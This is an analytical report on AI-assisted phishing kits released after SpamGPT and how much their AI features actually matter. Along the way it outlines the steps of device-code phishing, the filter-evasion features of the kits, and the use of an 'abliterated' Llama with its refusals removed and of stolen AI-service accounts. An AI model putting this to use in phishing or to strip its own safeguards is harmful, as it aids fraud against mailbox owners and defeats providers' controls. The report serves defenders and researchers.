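Researchers described several more kits that combined AI with other phishing tools in the 15 months after Varonis reported on SpamGPT. These four show how the AI's job changed:

| Kit | Asking price | The AI's job | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| InboxPrime AI (October 2025) | $1,000 for the source code | Writing email templates | Logs of the software running, but no named victims |
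| Bluekit (April 2026) | Subscription, in tiers | Drafting campaigns | Live phishing sites by June 2026 |
| EvilTokens (February 2026) | $600 to $1,500, or $1,500 plus $500 a month | Finding fraud opportunities in hijacked mailboxes | More than 12,000 compromised mailboxes |
| TheMailer (November 2026) | $6,000 | Rewriting blocked emails | Too new to judge |

Other AI phishing kits from this period include Athena StealthRoute, which has an "AI Studio" (Maundrill, 2026, *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious*).

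The resemblance between these kits and SpamGPT does not show that they share code or authors. Researchers at Cisco Talos had much stronger evidence linking EvilTokens to a phishing panel called ARToken, because the two shared infrastructure and their software exchanged data in the same formats. Nobody has published comparable evidence about SpamGPT.

### InboxPrime AI

Of the four kits, InboxPrime AI was the most similar to SpamGPT. In *InboxPrime AI* (2025), the email-security company Abnormal AI says it first saw the kit in October 2025, a month after Varonis's report. The user picks a language, topic, length and tone from menus, and the AI writes a complete email that the user can save as a template.

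The kit can then vary the wording between recipients using spintax, a notation that lists alternative words and phrases for the software to choose from. This step needs no language model, and Cutwail's customers could already vary their emails in 2010.

A spam check looks for suspicious words, links and formatting, and suggests corrections. It is closer to Cutwail's check than to SpamGPT's, because it examines the text rather than where a test email landed.

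The kit sends mail through Gmail's own web interface, from hijacked or throwaway accounts, so its users don't need to find SMTP servers. Because the emails come from Gmail, they should pass sender authentication. The kit also changes each account's display name, which DMARC does not check.

The developer first rented out the kit, then began selling the source code in November 2025 for $1,000, a fifth of SpamGPT's asking price. Abnormal AI suggested the developer might have had enough customers, wanted to cash out, or been responding to buyers who feared a rented service would disappear.

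About 1,300 people belonged to the kit's online community, and Abnormal AI took this as a sign that the kit was not a scam. That is weak evidence, because members may never have bought anything. The system logs are stronger evidence because they record the software changing the display names of Gmail accounts, so at least that function seems to have worked. There is no comparable public evidence for SpamGPT.

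### Bluekit

Varonis had described SpamGPT from the platform's advertising. For *Meet Bluekit* (2026), published in April, its researchers got access to the control panel of Bluekit, a later kit, and tried the AI assistant.

The assistant's menu listed versions of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini and DeepSeek, but the researchers did not have the extra configuration these needed. They could use only the default, a version of Meta's Llama that somebody had "abliterated", or modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests.

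The researchers gave the assistant a detailed brief for an email to the head of security at an invented company. The email was supposed to imitate a Microsoft 365 security check and lead to a fake login page through a QR code. They expected a finished email, but the assistant returned a reasonable outline with placeholders for the links and QR code, and text that still needed editing.

The test used a single brief, and one of the commercial models might have done better. But it is the only published hands-on test of an AI assistant in any of these four kits, and the result was much less impressive than the advertising. A buyer could probably have got a better draft from an ordinary chatbot. This result is a reason not to assume much about SpamGPT's assistant.

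The rest of Bluekit was more capable, and its phishing technique does not require a language model. Netcraft's *Bluekit Phishing-as-a-Service* explains that the kit opens the real login page in a browser on the criminal's computer and streams the picture to the victim, who therefore logs in on the criminal's machine.

Varonis hoped to catch Bluekit in a live campaign but had not reported one by the end of April. ThreatCluster's *Bluekit Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Operational at Scale* (2026), a summary drawing on Netcraft's work, later reported about 70 new hostnames (web addresses for phishing pages) in one week in June. The hostnames show that somebody was setting up phishing sites, but not how many people fell for them.

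Bluekit had more than 40 website templates in April, and by September it imitated 97 brands in 176 variants, according to Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026). The security company CloudSEK found that its operators sold it in several subscription tiers.

Varonis's test suggests that, as of April, Bluekit hijacked accounts mainly through its ready-made login pages and streamed browser, and that the AI assistant was an optional extra. The headline of the Malwarebytes article makes AI sound more important than that. The developer was adding features fast, so the assistant may have improved since April.

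### EvilTokens

The evidence of harm is by far the strongest for EvilTokens, which its operators launched in February 2026 and sold on Telegram. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) gives the price as $1,500 to join and $500 a month after that, or at least $7,000 for the first year. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) reports subscription tiers from $600 to $1,500. The operators may have changed their prices or sold several packages.

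One of its most widely used features was device-code phishing, which abuses a real Microsoft login process. It is awkward to type a password on a smart TV or a printer, so Microsoft lets the device display a short code, which its owner enters in a browser on a phone or computer. In the criminal version:

1. The criminal starts a login and receives a code from Microsoft.
2. The victim gets a phishing email with a reason to enter that code, such as a shared file.
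3. The victim enters it on Microsoft's genuine page and completes any multi-factor authentication.
4. Microsoft gives the criminal's device access to the victim's account.

The criminal never needs the password, and changing it may not end the criminal's access. Checking the login page's address does not help either, because the page is real.

EvilTokens had an AI assistant for writing phishing emails, but Microsoft was more worried about what its AI could do after a break-in. It could summarise and translate the victim's mail, find conversations about payments, work out who could approve the payments, suggest whom to impersonate and draft a message in that person's name. Microsoft said that criminals used to take days or weeks to find opportunities for this kind of fraud, and that EvilTokens did most of that work within minutes.

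Language models are more useful to fraudsters for searching hacked mailboxes than for writing templates. A hacked mailbox may hold thousands of emails, perhaps in a foreign language, and the fraudster needs to find the few that mention an unpaid invoice. A message about that invoice, sent from the real account, will also pass the usual authentication checks.

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit announced the takedown on 22 September 2026. Greig reported that Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a health-sector security non-profit, had obtained a US court's permission to act. Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled another 150 domains. London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, on suspicion of money laundering and of making articles for use in fraud. Microsoft called them alleged operators of the service. Both were on bail when the news broke.

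Microsoft linked EvilTokens to more than 12,000 compromised mailboxes in over 10,000 organisations. *See No EvilTokens* (Daniel, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that SpyCloud, a security company that helped with the takedown, had data on more than 8,700 compromised accounts. This gives Microsoft's figure some support, although both companies had an interest in presenting the operation as important.

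These figures count compromised mailboxes, so they don't measure how many frauds succeeded, how much money victims lost or how often customers used the AI. *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the platform used AI throughout the attack chain, but the trick with the code would work without it.

Microsoft told Greig that EvilTokens used AI models from several companies. It named only OpenAI, which it called an important partner in the disruption. So EvilTokens, like most earlier criminal chatbots, seems to have depended on models built by others.

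### What the 1,380% rise measures

Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw 1,380% more device-code phishing in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, or almost 15 times as much. If Huntress compared raw totals, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold, because the later period was two months shorter.

EvilTokens and its AI cannot account for the whole rise, although SC Media's headline attributes all of it to them. EvilTokens launched only in February and had competitors. The security company Securonix names DEBULL, ARToken and versions of Tycoon 2FA alongside EvilTokens in its account of this kind of attack.

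The identity-management company Okta reported signs that some criminals had switched to device-code phishing from an older technique, in which they intercept a login as it passes through their own server. Device-code attacks could therefore rise steeply while total phishing rose much less. The rise probably also looks large because it started from a low level. Microsoft wrote in April that earlier device-code attacks were typically narrow in scope.

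Huntress found no two identical phishing messages across hundreds of incidents and inferred that the criminals were using AI to personalise them. That is plausible, but spintax can also make every message different. Personal details that a template could not contain would be stronger evidence.

The figure is good evidence that device-code phishing became much more common, and Huntress linked much of it to subscription kits. The figure does not show how much of the increase was due to AI rather than to the technique working well and having become easy to rent.

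### TheMailer

TheMailer was designed to get mail into the inbox, a problem SpamGPT's sellers claimed to have solved. Udinmwen reported on 22 November 2026, apparently from research by Varonis, that it cost $6,000 and connected to six chatbots, including Claude and ChatGPT. It tested emails against spam filters, rewrote the blocked ones until they got through, and removed patterns that made text look machine-written.

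This automates the step that SpamGPT left to its users, so the AI does part of the delivery work as well as the writing.

Rewriting an email should make little difference if a provider blocks it because the server has a history of spam or because the message fails DMARC. Each failed test may further damage the sender's reputation. The promise to remove signs of AI writing is a bigger threat to the defences that Varonis recommended against SpamGPT, which included software that detects AI-written phishing.

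TheMailer is also self-hosted, so buyers run it on their own machines. Microsoft could take EvilTokens offline because its customers depended on websites that the operators controlled, but nobody can switch off every copy of a self-hosted kit or of InboxPrime AI's source code. The chatbot companies could still close the accounts that TheMailer's users rely on, although this is less of an obstacle when users can choose from six chatbots.

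By early December, TheMailer had been in the news for only two weeks, too short a time for much evidence of its use to emerge.

### Does AI-written phishing get more clicks?

The largest relevant experiment had about 7,700 participants and was part of a university's phishing-awareness training. Stefan Czybik and colleagues presented it in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026.

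The researchers compared generic emails, some by humans and some by a language model, with emails that a language model had personalised using profiles built from web searches. Humans also wrote some personalised emails by hand. The click rates were:

- 3.9% for generic emails
- 10.0% for emails that the AI personalised
- 24.2% for emails that humans personalised

On these figures, 100,000 generic emails would get 3,900 clicks, and the same number of AI-personalised emails would get 10,000. At the study's estimate of $0.03 per email, the personalisation would cost $3,000, or about 50 cents for each extra click.

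A criminal might not do as well as Czybik and colleagues, who had the cooperation of the university's security team. The researchers found public information about 3,310 people, well under half the number of participants, and university staff may be easier to look up than most people. But humans achieved 24.2%, so AI-personalised emails might improve a lot as models get better.

SpamGPT's assistant reportedly supplied templates, so the more relevant comparison is between generic emails written by AI and by humans. The experiment found no advantage for the AI-written emails that would justify paying for them.

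AI did better in Heiding and colleagues' *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment with 112 participants. Up to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, clearly more than clicked on standard phishing templates. Emails that humans wrote using a set of psychological rules got even more clicks.

The two results are compatible if AI writes better than a careless human but no better than a competent one. In that case, SpamGPT's assistant would have most helped buyers who could not write a convincing email in their victims' language, though they could get the same help from almost any chatbot.

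### What $5,000 would buy

The cost of producing text does not explain SpamGPT's asking price, which would pay for about 167,000 personalised emails at $0.03 each. The study also gives a total of $150 for the 3,310 people with public information, or about $0.045 each, which would lower the number to about 110,000.

The comparison is rough because the $0.03 covers only the cost of running an existing system, while SpamGPT's buyers would also have been paying to avoid building one. They may also have wanted an assistant that did not refuse their requests, but that was not scarce either, since Rapid7 found that free tools and stolen accounts for legitimate AI services were often the default at the cheap end of the market.

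In its June 2026 account of the whole market, Rapid7 offers two explanations for a price like SpamGPT's. One is that the value of expensive criminal AI services lies in things like the operator's reliability and how well the service connects with other criminal tools. On this view, buyers paid SpamGPT's $5,000 price mostly for the sending tools, the inbox check, the training course and the support.

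The other explanation is hype, since Rapid7 found that some services in this volatile market are just public models repackaged at inflated prices.

The other kits' prices fit both explanations. EvilTokens shows that criminals will use a service that costs thousands of dollars a year if it gets them into accounts. But InboxPrime AI offered email writing, a spam check and sending for $1,000, which makes SpamGPT's $5,000 look expensive for a bulk mailer. That price would make sense if SpamGPT's delivery tools worked unusually well, but there is no public evidence that they did.

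### Do the kits create new criminals?

Security companies often claim that these products let unskilled people phish. Abnormal AI wrote that the barrier to large-scale AI phishing had "essentially disappeared". Huntress's chief executive, Kyle Hanslovan, told Axios that automation "democratizes access to anybody". Varonis had made a similar claim about SpamGPT.

The kits reduce the skill needed for particular tasks. Someone who rents EvilTokens, for example, does not have to understand how Microsoft's login codes work. But phishing kits did this long before they contained AI, so the question is how much the AI adds. A newcomer still has to find a seller, risk being cheated, pay hundreds or thousands of dollars, and turn stolen access into money without getting caught.

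None of these companies counted first-time offenders. To support the claim, someone would need to know who the customers were and what they had done before, perhaps from a seized customer database. The two men arrested over EvilTokens are alleged operators, so their cases provide little information about its customers.

Rapid7 also thinks that AI lets less skilled people do this work, but it gives at least as much weight to existing criminals getting faster at routine jobs such as drafting, translating and sorting stolen data. The evidence from EvilTokens fits the second effect better, because its most distinctive feature saved time for people who had already broken into a mailbox.

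AI may have helped the people who make phishing kits more than the people who use them. Greig reported that investigators found EvilTokens was largely "vibe coded", meaning that a language model wrote most of the software. If criminals can build a service that compromises 12,000 mailboxes this way, more kits are likely to follow, whether or not their built-in assistants work well.
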